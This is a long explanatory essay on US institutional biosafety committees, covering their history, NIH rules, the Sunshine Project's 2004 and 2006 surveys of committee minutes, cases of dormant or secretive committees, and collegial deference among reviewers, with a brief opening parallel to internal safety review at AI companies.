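# Collegial deference and inactivity in institutional biosafety committees, and the parallel with internal review at AI companies

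## What institutional biosafety committees are and who sits on them

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) is a local board that reviews potentially hazardous biological research before it begins. In the United States, any institution that receives money for recombinant DNA research from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical science, must have one. Recombinant DNA is genetic material spliced together from different sources, often to give a microbe or an animal a new property. Much of this work carries little risk, but some could infect a laboratory worker or let an altered organism escape. The committee decides under what precautions, if any, an experiment may go ahead.

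Most members of a typical committee work for the institution whose research they review, so they know the laboratories and also have to judge their colleagues' work. AI companies have recently given groups of their own employees a similar job, assessing whether a model is safe to train or release. The committees' history may be some guide to how well that internal review will work.

### How local committees got the job

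In the early 1970s Paul Berg, Janet Mertz and other researchers at Stanford University worked out how to insert foreign DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*. A panel of scientists led by Berg warned in 1974 that some of the resulting molecules could be hazardous, and the next year the National Academy of Sciences held a meeting on the risks at Asilomar, in California. The official summary of the meeting did not contain the word "regulation". The participants were mostly senior scientists, with a few lawyers and officials, according to *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees*, a 2022 investigation by the magazine Undark. Some people had wanted technicians, custodians and members of the public there too.

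The organizers did want experiments reviewed at each institution. NIH's *IBCs in a Changing Research Landscape* summarizes a 2001 conference at which W. Emmett Barkley, a biosafety specialist who had taken part, recalled the plan. Investigators would assess the risks of their own experiments, and a knowledgeable local committee would review the containment quickly, taking local circumstances into account. Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH when it issued its Guidelines in June 1976, told the same conference that the agency did not want to regulate the research. NIH modeled the biosafety committees on institutional review boards, the local committees that protect human subjects, which scientists had gradually come to accept.

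Committees originally had a smaller role than they do now. They certified that containment and training were adequate and advised on policy, but they did not judge scientific merit. According to Barkley, a 1978 revision emphasized both their authority to approve certain experiments on NIH's behalf and the need for them to determine the necessary safeguards independently.

Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a bill to have an independent commission regulate genetic engineering instead. Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, told Undark that major scientific organizations rallied to defeat it, and she has described the goal of the Asilomar settlement as self-governance. Her account is brief and does not cover the arguments that moved votes in Congress. David Clem, a city councillor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, voiced the objection behind such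 proposals in 1976, when he complained that a single agency with a vested interest would fund, encourage, and police the research. Pressure for a commission probably also faded because many of the feared harms never materialized and public anxiety fell.

### The rules and what stands behind them

Institutions must follow the NIH Guidelines as a condition of NIH funding for recombinant or synthetic DNA research. If an institution receives any such support, all research of this kind on its premises must comply, regardless of who funds it.

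A committee needs at least five members who together understand the technology and can identify risks to public health or the environment. At least two must have no other affiliation with the institution and must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and environmental protection; NIH gives local health officials as one example. Some kinds of work require additional members, such as an expert in plant or animal containment. The committee must also include a biosafety officer, the institution's professional safety specialist, if the institution works at the two highest containment levels, grows cultures of more than ten litres, or studies gene drives (genetic elements that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows). NIH recommends, but does not require, a member from the laboratory technical staff.

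The federal conflict-of-interest rule is narrow. Members may not help review or approve a project if they have been involved in it, expect to be, or have a direct financial interest in it, except to supply information the committee requests. Institutions can go further. At an April 2022 meeting, the vice chair of the University of Washington's committee reminded members that a shared grant or a family relationship also counts as a conflict of interest (*IBC Meeting Minutes*, 2022). But the federal rule does not stop a member from voting on the work of a friend, a department head, or a senior professor who will later vote on that member's tenure.

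The Guidelines encourage institutions to open meetings to the public and require them to release minutes on request. Institutions must now also post the minutes of every meeting held since 1 June 2025 on a public website, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. NIH began publishing the rosters of all active committees, including members' names, on the same date, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), a notice to its researchers.

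NIH can respond to violations by suspending, limiting or ending its funding of the project concerned and of other recombinant research at the institution, or by requiring the institution to get NIH's approval before starting any recombinant project. These are severe penalties for a research university, but NIH can impose them only if somebody notices a problem. Jessica Tucker, then a senior NIH policy official, told Undark that the agency does not audit committees because it does not see auditing as a funder's role.

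A separate body of law covers select agents, the pathogens and toxins whose possession the federal government regulates because they could serve as weapons or do severe harm. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture administer binding requirements, including background checks on staff and detailed specifications for laboratories. Federal inspectors check compliance, and violators face fines. The two systems overlap only partly. Most public health laboratories do no NIH-sponsored research but do handle dangerous pathogens under the select agent program, according to *National Institute of Health Launches Biosafety Modernization Initiative*, from the Association of Public Health Laboratories. A university can also need its committee's approval to splice genes into a harmless bacterium without ever handling a select agent.

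In August 2026 NIH published a draft policy to replace the Guidelines, with comments open until 19 October. NIH planned to issue a final version in the fall (*Biosafety Modernization Initiative*, 2026). NIH (2026) proposes to extend the rules from recombinant DNA to biohazards generally, including unmodified agents that cause human disease, and to make a standard template for minutes compulsory. The draft would also let one or a few members approve specified classes of experiment, mostly low-risk, on the committee's behalf without a committee vote, which the present rules forbid.

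### One protocol, from submission to vote

Suppose a virologist wants to alter the genes of a dengue virus and infect mice with it. As principal investigator, she leads the project, writes the research plan (called the protocol), and makes the first assessment of its risk. The NIH Guidelines sort organisms into four risk groups, from those that do not make healthy adults ill to those that cause serious disease for which treatment is not usually available. Dengue viruses are in Risk Group 2, which covers organisms that cause disease that is rarely serious and for which prevention or treatment is often available.

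She must then propose a biosafety level, which describes the laboratory rather than the organism. The four levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4, each combine working practices, safety equipment and building design, and range from basic laboratory practice to the strictest isolation. The level often has the same number as the risk group, but it doesn't have to. The Guidelines accept BSL-2 for growing dengue viruses in culture but recommend stricter containment for infecting animals with them, so reviewers could disagree about the right level for this protocol.

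Her registration form lists the source of the genetic material, the sequence she will insert, the host and vector (the carrier that delivers the sequence), and the containment she proposes. She also identifies the part of the Guidelines that covers the work, since some experiments only require her to notify the committee when they start and others are exempt. At many institutions, the biosafety officer or the committee's chair checks that classification, according to NIH's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Self-Assessment Tool* (2014).

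Zach Adelman, who chaired the institutional biosafety committee at Virginia Tech, told Undark that protocols there ran to 50 or 100 pages. He assigned each one to members with relevant expertise, and when nobody at the university knew the pathogen, he looked for a reviewer at another institution. The committee considered the researcher's experience, the laboratory space and the staff's training.

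NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes* allows members to exchange comments by email before a meeting, but requires them to vote at a meeting where someone takes minutes. The Guidelines do not define a quorum or specify how often a committee should meet. Members can approve the dengue protocol as written, approve it on condition that the mouse work moves to a laboratory with stricter containment, postpone the decision, or refuse. The committee then notifies the investigator, who may not begin until it approves. After that, the committee reviews the work periodically, and the investigator must submit any change to the protocol for review.

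The committee's review starts from the investigator's own description of the work. If she leaves something out or never submits the protocol, the members may have nothing to examine.

### Who the members are

The most detailed early evidence on membership comes from *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress. A House committee had asked GAO whether biosafety committees were fit to judge the release of engineered organisms into the environment. Investigators examined membership records at NIH and sent a questionnaire to the chairs of all 312 registered committees. Of the 261 who replied (84 percent), 205 were from what GAO called the public sector, meaning institutions bound by the Guidelines, and 56 were from companies that mostly followed them voluntarily. GAO promised the chairs confidentiality,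 which should have encouraged candour, but they were still describing their own committees.

Most members had backgrounds in genetic engineering, although a comparison with 1978 records for 30 of the committees showed that other disciplines had gained ground. Genetic engineering was also the most common background among the unaffiliated members, so the people in the two outside seats were much more often independent of the institution than of the profession. Chairs rated genetic engineering the least valuable background for an outside member and public health the most valuable, yet only about a quarter of committees had an outside member from public health. Although 45 percent of chairs thought it very or moderately important to have an ecologist among the institution's own members, only one committee had one.

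It is harder to say whether the outsiders made a difference. In the public sector, 65 percent of chairs agreed that community members promoted impartial review of colleagues' proposals, and 44 percent agreed that community members had contributed very little, so some chairs must have agreed with both statements.

GAO concluded that committees generally complied with the Guidelines, but several of its own figures give some reason to doubt that. A quarter of public-sector committees had not held a single full meeting on recombinant DNA in the previous 24 months. Some of them had nothing to discuss, since about a tenth of the institutions had done no such research in that time, but a good many probably did. In 7 percent of the public-sector committees that answered the question, the chair alone decided every proposal that needed review. Thirty-five percent of public-sector chairs thought it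 at least somewhat likely that research requiring review was going on without their committee's knowledge, and 93 percent said their committee rarely if ever denied approval.

Montana State University supplied an example while the study was under way. Gary Strobel, who held the university's only endowed research chair, injected altered bacteria into elm trees in June 1987 to test a treatment for Dutch elm disease, and wrote to the biosafety committee for its review about four weeks later. GAO learned that the university had done recombinant DNA research for several years but had set up a committee only in December 1986; the committee's chairman and an administrator blamed lethargy among the administration and some researchers. The new committee did not defer to Strobel. It called for strict sanctions, and the university's president gave him a personal reprimand. (The committee also found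 that the bacteria probably contained no recombinant DNA, so that he had likely broken the Environmental Protection Agency's rules and not NIH's.)

Later surveys cover resources and procedure more than members' backgrounds. Undark reports that surveys of hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010 found that many were failing to train their members and many approved research without the full committee. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions had no formal process for making sure that relevant experiments reached the committee. *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, a more recent national survey, found that 57 percent of institutions had at least one full-time employee supporting the biosafety committee, compared with 86 percent for the animal research committee and 85 percent for the human subjects committee. Most of the biosafety committees also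 reviewed hazards beyond those the Guidelines require, so their lower staffing does not simply reflect a narrower job.

### Dormancy, secrecy and deference

A biosafety committee can fail in at least three ways, and the evidence needed to show each is different.

A dormant committee exists on paper but does not meet or does not review research. Showing that a committee is dormant requires evidence that it was registered but has no record of meetings, and that its institution was running experiments that needed approval. The evidence of experiments matters because a committee with no protocols to review has no reason to meet. Minutes and grant records together can usually settle the question. An activist exposed inactive committees in roughly this way from 2004 onward by requesting their minutes.

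Secrecy means that a committee does its work but the institution keeps the record closed. A refused or unanswered request for minutes suggests secrecy, but outsiders cannot tell whether the institution is hiding its minutes or never took any. Only a later disclosure can show which is true. Redactions are weaker evidence, since NIH permits them and some are obviously justified, such as those that conceal the location of a dangerous pathogen.

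Collegial deference is a reviewer's tendency to approve a colleague's work, or to soften objections to it, because of professional ties, rank or expected reciprocity. A committee can defer even if it meets every month and publishes everything. Rarely refusing proposals does not prove deference, because most proposals may be safe and a competent biosafety officer will have fixed many of the others before the vote. Stronger evidence would be a member's testimony about holding back, similar protocols that received different decisions depending on who submitted them, or outside reviewers who demanded stricter containment for work the local committee had approved. Minutes alone will rarely provide such evidence, since they record only the objections that members raised.

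## The Sunshine Project's requests for committee minutes, 2003 to 2007

Edward Hammond began asking biosafety committees for their minutes while looking for weapons research. He and a German colleague had founded the Sunshine Project in 1999 to campaign for the control of biological weapons, and they expected the subject to stay obscure, according to Undark. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress and the Bush administration put billions of dollars into defences against bioterrorism, and the number of laboratories studying dangerous pathogens grew quickly. Nobody in the federal government knew for sure how many there were, as Representative Bart Stupak complained at an October 2007 hearing (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Germs, Viruses, and Secrets*, 2008).

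Many private laboratories fall outside open-records laws, but Hammond could still request committee minutes from those bound by the NIH Guidelines. Any institution bound by the Guidelines had agreed to give its committee's minutes to members of the public who asked.

Hammond sent a request to at least one university in 2003, and in January 2004 he faxed about 390 committees at universities, research institutes, companies and government laboratories. *Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny* (Field, 2005), an article in the Chronicle of Higher Education, reports that he asked each committee for the minutes of its last two meetings and whether its institution was registered to handle select agents. Some universities refused to answer the second question, which they had no legal duty to answer. Biosafety officers and university lawyers debated on email lists whether to reply at all, and one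 officer vowed to respond only if NIH gave the instruction. By late March, 70 percent had replied. Hammond sent dozens of reminders, and on 3 May he filed his first complaint, asking NIH to suspend payments to nine institutions that had not answered.

He published the results later that year in a report called *Mandate for Failure*. By then the number of committees had grown to 439, according to a summary in the UCSD Guardian, a student newspaper (*Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*).

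For the second, more ambitious survey, in 2006, Hammond wrote to 444 committees registered with NIH. By 20 March, 436 of them had received his letter, according to the Sunshine Project's notice *Sunshine Project 2006 IBC Survey* (2006). He gave them about six weeks to reply and warned that he would complain to NIH about any that didn't. This time he wanted three years of minutes, enough to compare with each institution's research grants.

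### A bigger job for the same committees

Just before the first survey, a National Academies panel chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink had proposed giving these committees much more to do. The panel, whose 2003 report is usually called the Fink report, was worried about dual-use research, meaning legitimate work that others could use for hostile purposes. Existing rules protected laboratory workers and the environment from accidents, but no body was responsible for assessing, before an experiment began, whether its results might help someone make a weapon.

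The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* lists seven kinds of experiment that should prompt review, including those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen more virulent or easier to transmit, or help a pathogen escape detection. The panel recommended using institutional biosafety committees as the "first review tier" for all seven, whoever paid for the research. Investigators would mark on the usual registration form whether their project fell into one of the categories. The local committee would then weigh the benefits against the dangers, and either let the work proceed or refer it to an enlarged version of NIH's national Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. Unless a funding agency flagged the proposal, a worrying experiment would reach the national committee only if the local one noticed it and referred it.

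The panel wrote that committee members would need substantial education in the new risks, and that many committees might have to add experts in immunology, virology, pathology and epidemiology. These changes would improve a working committee, but the panel's recommendations did not address the possibility that some committees were not meeting. The panel thought the Guidelines had proved "remarkably flexible and effective", and one of its members, W. Emmett Barkley, told Field that the safe growth of recombinant DNA research showed the committees' value. That safe growth is some evidence that the research was less dangerous than people feared in the 1970s, but much weaker evidence that local review made it safe, because research with few real hazards would have been safe under idle committees too.

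The Bush administration accepted the plan and in March 2004 announced a national advisory board to write guidelines for dual-use research. Hammond was sending his faxes just as the government prepared to give the committees a harder and more sensitive task. He argued that broadening their mandate would be "unsound, and potentially dangerous." Mark Wheelis, a microbiologist at the University of California, Davis, who studied biological weapons, agreed that the committees would first have to stop acting as a rubber stamp.

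### What came back in 2004

Field reported that 82 percent of public universities and 79 percent of private ones eventually replied, compared with 45 percent of biotechnology companies. About two-thirds of the public universities and 57 percent of the private ones produced minutes that showed the committee reviewing protocols.

By these figures, at most roughly a third of public universities and 43 percent of private ones could have had a dormant committee, since a committee that had recently reviewed protocols at a meeting was not dormant. The true share was probably much lower. About half of the universities that might have had one had never replied, and several of the others said they reviewed protocols without meeting. Tulane University, which was building three new high-containment laboratories, told Hammond it had no documents to give him, and the committee's chairman said members had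 done their business by telephone and email until 2004. The Medical College of Wisconsin said its committee had reviewed 222 protocols in three and a half years, but could document this only with approval letters.

Other universities had held meetings but gave Hammond poor records or none. The Medical College of Georgia said it had left protocols out of its minutes to keep its researchers anonymous. Washington University in St. Louis offered to let the Sunshine Project read the minutes on site but would not supply copies. The University of Hawaii's biosafety officer sent minutes of two meetings and later acknowledged having written them for Hammond from memory.

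According to the UCSD Guardian, Hammond judged that fewer than 5 percent of committees provided an "adequate" level of public oversight, a much harsher assessment than the reply rates would suggest. He was grading openness as well as activity, so the figure does not measure the share of committees doing their job. For example, he thought most University of California campuses had committees that appeared to operate, but he faulted them for editing their minutes heavily and inconsistently.

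In *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond*, prepared for the 2007 hearing, Hammond (2007) claimed that only "a relatively small number" of committees regularly met and reviewed research. This went further than his 2004 results supported, since more than half of the universities he polled had shown him minutes of the kind he was asking for. But the claim isn't flatly inconsistent with those results, because two sets of minutes can't show that a committee met regularly, and companies did worse than universities.

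### Five institutions

The individual cases are more persuasive than the totals, because many of the damaging facts came from the institutions themselves.

The University of Georgia's committee was responsible for reviewing research at a Department of Agriculture poultry laboratory in Athens, Georgia. Scientists there did the first experiments to reconstruct major genes of the 1918 influenza virus, which had caused one of the deadliest pandemics on record. In 2003 Hammond asked for the minutes of the committee's review, but the committee had not reviewed the work. It does not appear to have met until 23 March 2006, a few days after his second survey letter arrived, and its members spent that meeting introducing themselves and discussing what a biosafety committee should do. This is about as clear a case of dormancy as the requests produced, because a known experiment called for review and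 there was no sign that the committee was active. Another body, perhaps within the Department of Agriculture, may have checked the influenza work, but Hammond does not discuss that possibility or give the university's explanation.

Utah State University had a virology institute that advertised its large collection of potential biological weapons agents. By the university's own account, its committee had approved at least 48 protocols before the committee was organized. The only minutes the university could produce were from an emergency meeting, the committee's first, called after Hammond's request. At that meeting the leaders gave the members a list of the projects they had supposedly approved over the previous six and a half years. Field separately gave a similar account, in which the university supplied minutes from February 2004 and a list of projects approved between 1998 and 2003, then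 did not reply when Hammond asked for minutes going back to 2000. The committee was dormant, but somebody at Utah State was evidently issuing approvals in its name. Neither account identifies who that was or how carefully they read the protocols.

Emory University in Atlanta is a less obvious case, because its committee did meet. Between 2001 and 2004 the members heard general staff presentations on biological, chemical and radiation safety, and rarely had questions or comments, according to Hammond. They did not review the biosafety of any research project at these meetings. Emory told the Chronicle that protocols had been reviewed, though not by the full committee or at a formal meeting, and that the full committee had begun voting in the autumn of 2004. Because the committee itself had reviewed no research, Emory belongs with Georgia and Utah State under dormancy, but the practical consequences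 may have been milder. If a competent biosafety officer and a few scientists were reading every protocol, Emory's laboratories could have been safe. The arrangement probably did lose the participation of the community members, who have no role in a review outside the committee.

When asked for minutes in 2004, North Carolina State University could produce only an email from the committee's chair, a junior faculty member who was leaving for a job elsewhere. He wrote that he, not the committee, had reviewed and approved every protocol for the past year, and that nothing had required the committee's attention. The email contains no sign that he approved anything dangerous, but the arrangement was highly exposed to collegial deference, because a junior scientist who wanted to refuse a senior colleague's protocol would have had to do it alone and couldn't have said that the committee had outvoted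 him. GAO had found some chairs doing the same in 1987. When Hammond asked North Carolina State again in 2006, he received a jumble of documents from what looked like an attempt to get a committee going.

Rockefeller University, a major biomedical research institute in New York, is better classed as secretive than inactive. In 2004 it refused to provide any records and demanded that the Sunshine Project state that the university had "fully complied" with the request. It eventually disclosed that its committee had met once in 2003, to review a single project, and had not met before that since 1998. But Rockefeller told Field that the committee had reviewed 161 protocols between January 2000 and July 2004, or about three a month, by polling its members electronically. The university also maintained that this electronic record, including the polls, was exempt from public disclosure, so outsiders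 could not see the only evidence that could have confirmed the claim. Rockefeller later became more open. When Undark asked eight New York-area institutions for minutes in October 2021, none had supplied any after six weeks, but Rockefeller was one of four that eventually sent minutes and an invitation to a meeting.

A refusal can also hide an inactive committee. Mount Sinai Medical Center, also in New York, first said its minutes were available only on a "need to know basis". After a long correspondence, it revealed that it had no minutes because its committee did not meet.

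Written records could also describe meetings that had not happened. AlphaVax, a North Carolina biotechnology company that had received about $42 million in NIH grants since 2002, emailed safety documents to its committee's members and then wrote a memo granting approval. According to one memo, the committee "met and reviewed" a protocol change on 12 July 2006, but the company conceded that the committee had not met since May 2003. Hammond could catch the false record because of that admission, but someone who saw only the memo would have taken it as proof of a meeting.

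### Matching grants to minutes

Hammond's most systematic evidence came from the 2006 survey. He worked on it with Margaret Race, an ecologist at the SETI Institute in California, which receives NASA funding. (NASA followed high-containment laboratories because it may one day need one for samples from Mars, as Hammond explained to a puzzled congressman.)

They chose 100 institutions from the replies, all with laboratories at BSL-3 or above, and left out those that seemed to use BSL-3 only for HIV. They then searched three years of each committee's minutes for projects that needed BSL-3, and three databases of federal research grants for awards to the same institution for work that appeared to need it. If a committee was doing its job and keeping good records, its minutes should have included a review matching each of these grants.

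| What the minutes showed | Institutions | Share of the 68 with relevant grants |
|---|---|---|
| Review of every relevant grant | 2 | 3% |
| Review of at least half, but not all | 11 | 16% |
| Review of some, but fewer than half | 28 | 41% |
| Review of none | 27 | 40% |
| No relevant grants to look for | 32 | not applicable |

Hammond told Congress that full matching was impossible at 98 percent of these institutions. That figure includes the 32 where he had found no relevant grants for a committee to review. The last column leaves them out and recalculates the shares for the other 68. The share without a full match hardly changes, at 66 of the 68, or 97 percent. But the share with no matches at all rises from 27 to 40 percent, so including the 32 made the worst result look less common than it was.

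A missing match is harder to interpret, because only 27 percent of the 100 committees routinely named the organisms in their minutes, and only 12 percent described the host and vector. If a university had a grant to study plague and its minutes recorded only that the committee had approved "protocol 04-17", Hammond and Race could not have connected the two, however thorough the review had been. The failure to name organisms could alone explain a large part of the mismatch.

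Some of the grants may not have needed the committee's approval. The Guidelines covered recombinant DNA, and a third of the committees reviewed nothing else. NIH preferred them to review other hazardous biology too, but an experiment with unmodified plague bacteria could lawfully go ahead without their approval. It would still have counted against them in this comparison. A committee might also have approved a long-running project before the three years of minutes began.

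The minutes repeatedly recorded work on dangerous organisms, including anthrax, monkeypox and plague, for which Hammond and Race could find no federal grant. Hammond suggested that the grant databases covered grants from the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security poorly, or that the institutions were using other money.

Some of the 27 institutions with no matches probably had dormant committees, given what Hammond found at individual universities, but the comparison can't show how many. It does support his more careful claim that in the vast majority of cases an outsider could not verify that a local committee had overseen federally funded research. That finding is about secrecy and poor record-keeping, but it is still serious because NIH did not collect the minutes itself and relied largely on trust.

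### How far to trust the findings

Hammond campaigned openly. At the 2007 hearing he called for a moratorium on new biodefense laboratories and said that a program about a fifth of the existing size would meet the country's needs, though he acknowledged that this figure was his own judgment. He also wanted Congress to turn the Guidelines into law and apply them to every laboratory. Representative Michael Burgess, a Texas Republican, asked who paid for the Sunshine Project. Hammond answered that individuals and foundations did, and offered to give the committee a list of his major donors, according to the record published by the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Biosafety professionals found him abrasive. One told Undark he was "like a bulldozer", but David Gillum, a past president of the biosafety profession's main American association, said that a lot of what Hammond was saying made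 sense.

Hammond's politics probably affected which institutions he named and how he described them, but they are less reason to doubt what the institutions told him. When Field put the complaints to several of the universities, they mostly disputed what the missing minutes meant, not that they were missing. Hammond's requests had also led Texas A&M University to find and report a laboratory infection that it should have reported a year earlier, as the university's interim president told the same hearing.

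The universities' main defence was that they had misunderstood the rules, and NIH partly agreed. Officials in its Office of Biotechnology Activities, which oversaw the committees, said that the Guidelines were broadly written and open to several interpretations. On 14 May 2004, eleven days after Hammond's first complaint, the office's director sent every committee a set of questions and answers, *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings* (Patterson, 2004). She conceded that the Guidelines did not prescribe how detailed minutes should be, but advised committees to record the major points of discussion and the reasons for decisions, in enough detail to document that they had carried out their reviews.

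This makes the defence fairly good for a university that kept thin minutes, and reasonable for one that voted by email. The Guidelines did not specify how a committee had to meet. Allan Shipp, the office's director of outreach, told Field that a committee had to convene to satisfy the requirements on records and open meetings, but members would have had to infer this from rules on other subjects. Both Tulane and Rockefeller said their committees began meeting in person after NIH issued its guidance. The timing also affects the grant comparison, because the three years of minutes Hammond requested in 2006 began before the guidance was issued.

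The defence is much weaker for institutions that refused to hand over existing minutes, because the Guidelines already entitled the public to them. Patterson added that "the public" meant everyone, and that requiring people to travel to a reading room was generally inappropriate, so Washington University's offer was not enough. No reading of the rules would excuse Georgia or Utah State, whose committees had done no reviewing. Philip Chandler of the Medical College of Georgia, who chaired one of the committees Hammond had criticized, blamed the vagueness of the Guidelines. He wanted a law to replace them, arguing that people who like to flout guidelines can't flout rules. Barkley disagreed, and worried that regulation would make scientists discuss risks less openly.

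Neither survey was designed to detect deference. Hammond did find that one active committee, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, had made what he considered a serious mistake by approving work with Ebola DNA at a lower containment level than he believed the Guidelines required. He could find it only because the committee had kept usable minutes. Similarly, he noted that his list of laboratory accidents was skewed toward institutions that had been more open than others.

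Race (2008), in *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, a talk at Stanford University, drew on several years of survey data. She described serious and continuing problems in following the Guidelines and argued that the system needed immediate improvement or replacement. But she had helped Hammond develop the data in his testimony, so her agreement is not independent confirmation.

Other researchers surveyed committees about their own practices in 2002, 2007 and 2010. Their results are better confirmation because they don't depend on interpreting missing records. According to Undark, many committees admitted to reviewing research without the full committee, as Emory and North Carolina State had done, so those two do not seem to have been unusual cases that Hammond picked out to embarrass. The first survey came two years before his faxes, so it could not have been a reaction to them. The 2010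 survey still found gaps, which suggests that some of the weaknesses outlasted the publicity.

These surveys are less useful for judging how common dormancy was, because a committee that never meets is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire about its meetings. The best figure is still GAO's from 1987, when a quarter of public-sector committees had gone two years without a full meeting on recombinant DNA. Hammond's ceiling of about a third for public universities in 2004 means the rate there could have been similar or much lower.

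## What followed when NIH intervened: the Venter Institute and Virginia Tech

Between 2003 and 2007 the Sunshine Project sent NIH about 150 written complaints about biosafety committees, following up on its own requests for the committees' minutes. NIH could demand explanations and changes, and ultimately withdraw funding. In written testimony to Congress in 2007, Hammond said the complaints had done little to improve the system. The case he documented most fully was that of the Venter Institute, a genomics institute in Maryland, where NIH accepted the institute's own account of what had gone wrong. NIH went further at Virginia Tech, and a scientist who served on the committee there came away thinking that such committees can work.

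### Nine unreviewed projects

The Institute for Genomic Research in Rockville, which later became the Venter Institute, sequenced genomes, including those of potential biological weapons agents. It had about 400 research employees and 150 active projects. According to Hammond, its biosafety committee had met only twice by July 2004 and had spent one of those meetings on the format of its paperwork. He complained to NIH that month.

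On 25 October NIH wrote to the committee's chair, asking, among other things, whether the committee was reviewing research. The institute replied on 13 December that it had received its first NIH funding for a recombinant DNA project in early 1996, and that the committee "did not formally meet" in its early years. The committee did not meet at all until 2002. The institute had now found nine projects that it had not properly registered or put through review. It had another 116 active genetic engineering projects, but said these did not need the committee's oversight.

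The committee reviewed the nine projects after the fact in January 2005, as planned. At least five of them combined recombinant DNA with potential weapons agents. The minutes mention the bacteria that cause plague, glanders and melioidosis, and the fungus that causes valley fever. Seven investigators, including senior members of the institute's genomics groups, were responsible for these five projects. Hammond does not report whether the committee asked any of them to change their precautions. An NIH staff member called to confirm that the review had taken place, and on 13 May 2005 NIH wrote to the institute that its reply "satisfactorily addresses the issues".

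When Hammond asked for minutes again in July 2006, the institute had none from after January 2005. He says NIH told committees to meet at least once a year, although the Guidelines set no frequency.

This account comes from Hammond, who made the complaint. But he got the correspondence through freedom of information requests, and the institute itself admitted the most damaging facts in it. His conclusion that nothing really changed afterwards is less well supported. If only nine of the institute's 125 genetic engineering projects needed approval, it might not have started another that did in the next eighteen months. The work may also have been fairly safe, since Hammond acknowledges that none of the nine involved large quantities of pathogens.

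This more charitable reading holds only if the other 116 projects were really exempt. The institute had classified them itself, in the same letter where it admitted missing nine, and Hammond found no sign in the correspondence that NIH checked. This apparent lack of a check seems to me the most serious weakness in NIH's response, because nobody outside the institute was likely to look at those projects again.

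NIH continued to fund some of the same investigators. In June 2005 it announced that one of the scientists responsible for the unreviewed work would join the new national advisory board on dual-use research. Hammond called the appointment a reward, which is a little unfair, since an expert on pathogen genomes was an obvious candidate and an investigator can't get approval from a committee that doesn't meet. Still, other institutions could reasonably have concluded that they would face very few consequences for going years without a working committee.

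The Salk Institute in California may have drawn that conclusion. Hammond complained about its inactive committee on 1 September 2004. Two years later, Salk still had not reviewed its research to find out how many projects the committee had missed. NIH resisted his request for the investigation file, so he could not tell what the agency had asked Salk to do.

### Starting again at Virginia Tech

Zach Adelman, then a young insect geneticist, joined Virginia Tech's biosafety committee in 2007. Soon afterwards, NIH concluded that the committee was not functioning properly and made its members re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus, according to Undark.

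The full re-evaluation was a much broader remedy than the one NIH had accepted in Maryland, where the institute chose which projects to review again. Reviewing everything takes longer, but it can catch projects that the old committee wrongly approved. It probably also made individual objections less awkward, because no professor could complain that the committee had singled out his laboratory.

The original problems were different too. The Venter Institute's committee had been dormant for most of its existence. At Virginia Tech, Adelman recalled, the committee "wasn't really reviewing things well", and principal investigators were accustomed to "minimal review, rubber-stamping". He did not say why. Members may have been deferring to colleagues, but busy or badly trained members also approve things too easily, and surveys from the same decade found that many committees failed to train their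 members.

Adelman's later experience as chair is more informative about deference. He took the job while seeking tenure, which required the approval of more senior colleagues. As chair he sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their work did not meet the required standard, and some of these conversations became confrontational. Researchers took some time to get used to the new regime. He told Undark that the job was grueling but rewarding, and did not describe any retaliation.

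### Why it is hard to object to a colleague's work

When a senior professor proposes an experiment with inadequate containment, a chair in Adelman's position has a personal reason to ask for less than he would ask of a stranger, even if nobody threatens him. Insisting on a better laboratory may delay the work by months and antagonize someone who will vote on the chair's tenure. The experiment will probably cause no harm if he approves it, because most experiments with weak precautions don't infect anybody. If something does go wrong, the first person to suffer will probably be a technician or graduate student in the professor's laboratory.

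Tenure does not remove the problem. Most committee members are researchers, and many need the same committee to approve their own protocols. If a bacteriologist makes a virologist rewrite her protocol this year, she may be reviewing his next year. Mutual leniency is easier for everyone on the committee, and most of the people who bear the added risk aren't on it. Reviewing one another could instead make members stricter, if those who have had to meet demanding conditions resent colleagues who escape them. The current federal conflict-of-interest rule doesn't cover these reciprocal reviews.

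Adelman concluded that committees can be effective if they have a committed chair and strong university support. He did not say what support Virginia Tech provided, but some kinds would clearly strengthen a chair's position. A provost can refuse to overrule the chair when a professor complains, or can count committee work toward the chair's tenure. The university can also pay for biosafety staff, with whom Adelman worked closely, to find problems before the meeting and deliver some of the bad news. NIH's order may have helped similarly by letting the chair point to the funder's demands instead of his own judgment.

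Many universities may not provide this kind of support. Gillum and Vogel (2022) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that federal grants do not allow research projects to pay for biosafety staff, so institutions have to find the money elsewhere. The jobs are often badly paid and turnover is high. The white paper *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026), which draws on national surveys and interviews, found that implementation of the rules was uneven and depended heavily on each institution's resources and expertise.

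ABSA International (2026), the association of biosafety professionals, has asked NIH to set clear expectations for the authority and funding of biosafety oversight, comparable to those for the committees that review human and animal research. One person it surveyed said that almost all the biosafety professionals responding to NIH had spoken for themselves and not for their institutions, and took this as evidence that university leaders were not engaged. Biosafety professionals have an interest in gaining staff and authority for their own field, but their complaint is consistent with the national survey figures, which show biosafety committees well behind the other two in staffing.

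A system that relies on a committed chair is also vulnerable when that person leaves. Adelman has since moved to Texas A&M, but Virginia Tech's committee is still active. Virginia Tech's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) list at least sixteen people at a meeting that October, including a new chair, a biosafety officer and a local member with no university affiliation, though attendance doesn't show how hard they question their colleagues.

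I would not put too much weight on the contrast between the two institutions. Hammond was trying to show that NIH had failed, while Adelman was describing a committee he had helped run. Virginia Tech might have improved under a determined chair even if NIH had asked for less. But the contrast suggests that NIH can demand much more than an explanatory letter without cutting off anyone's funding.

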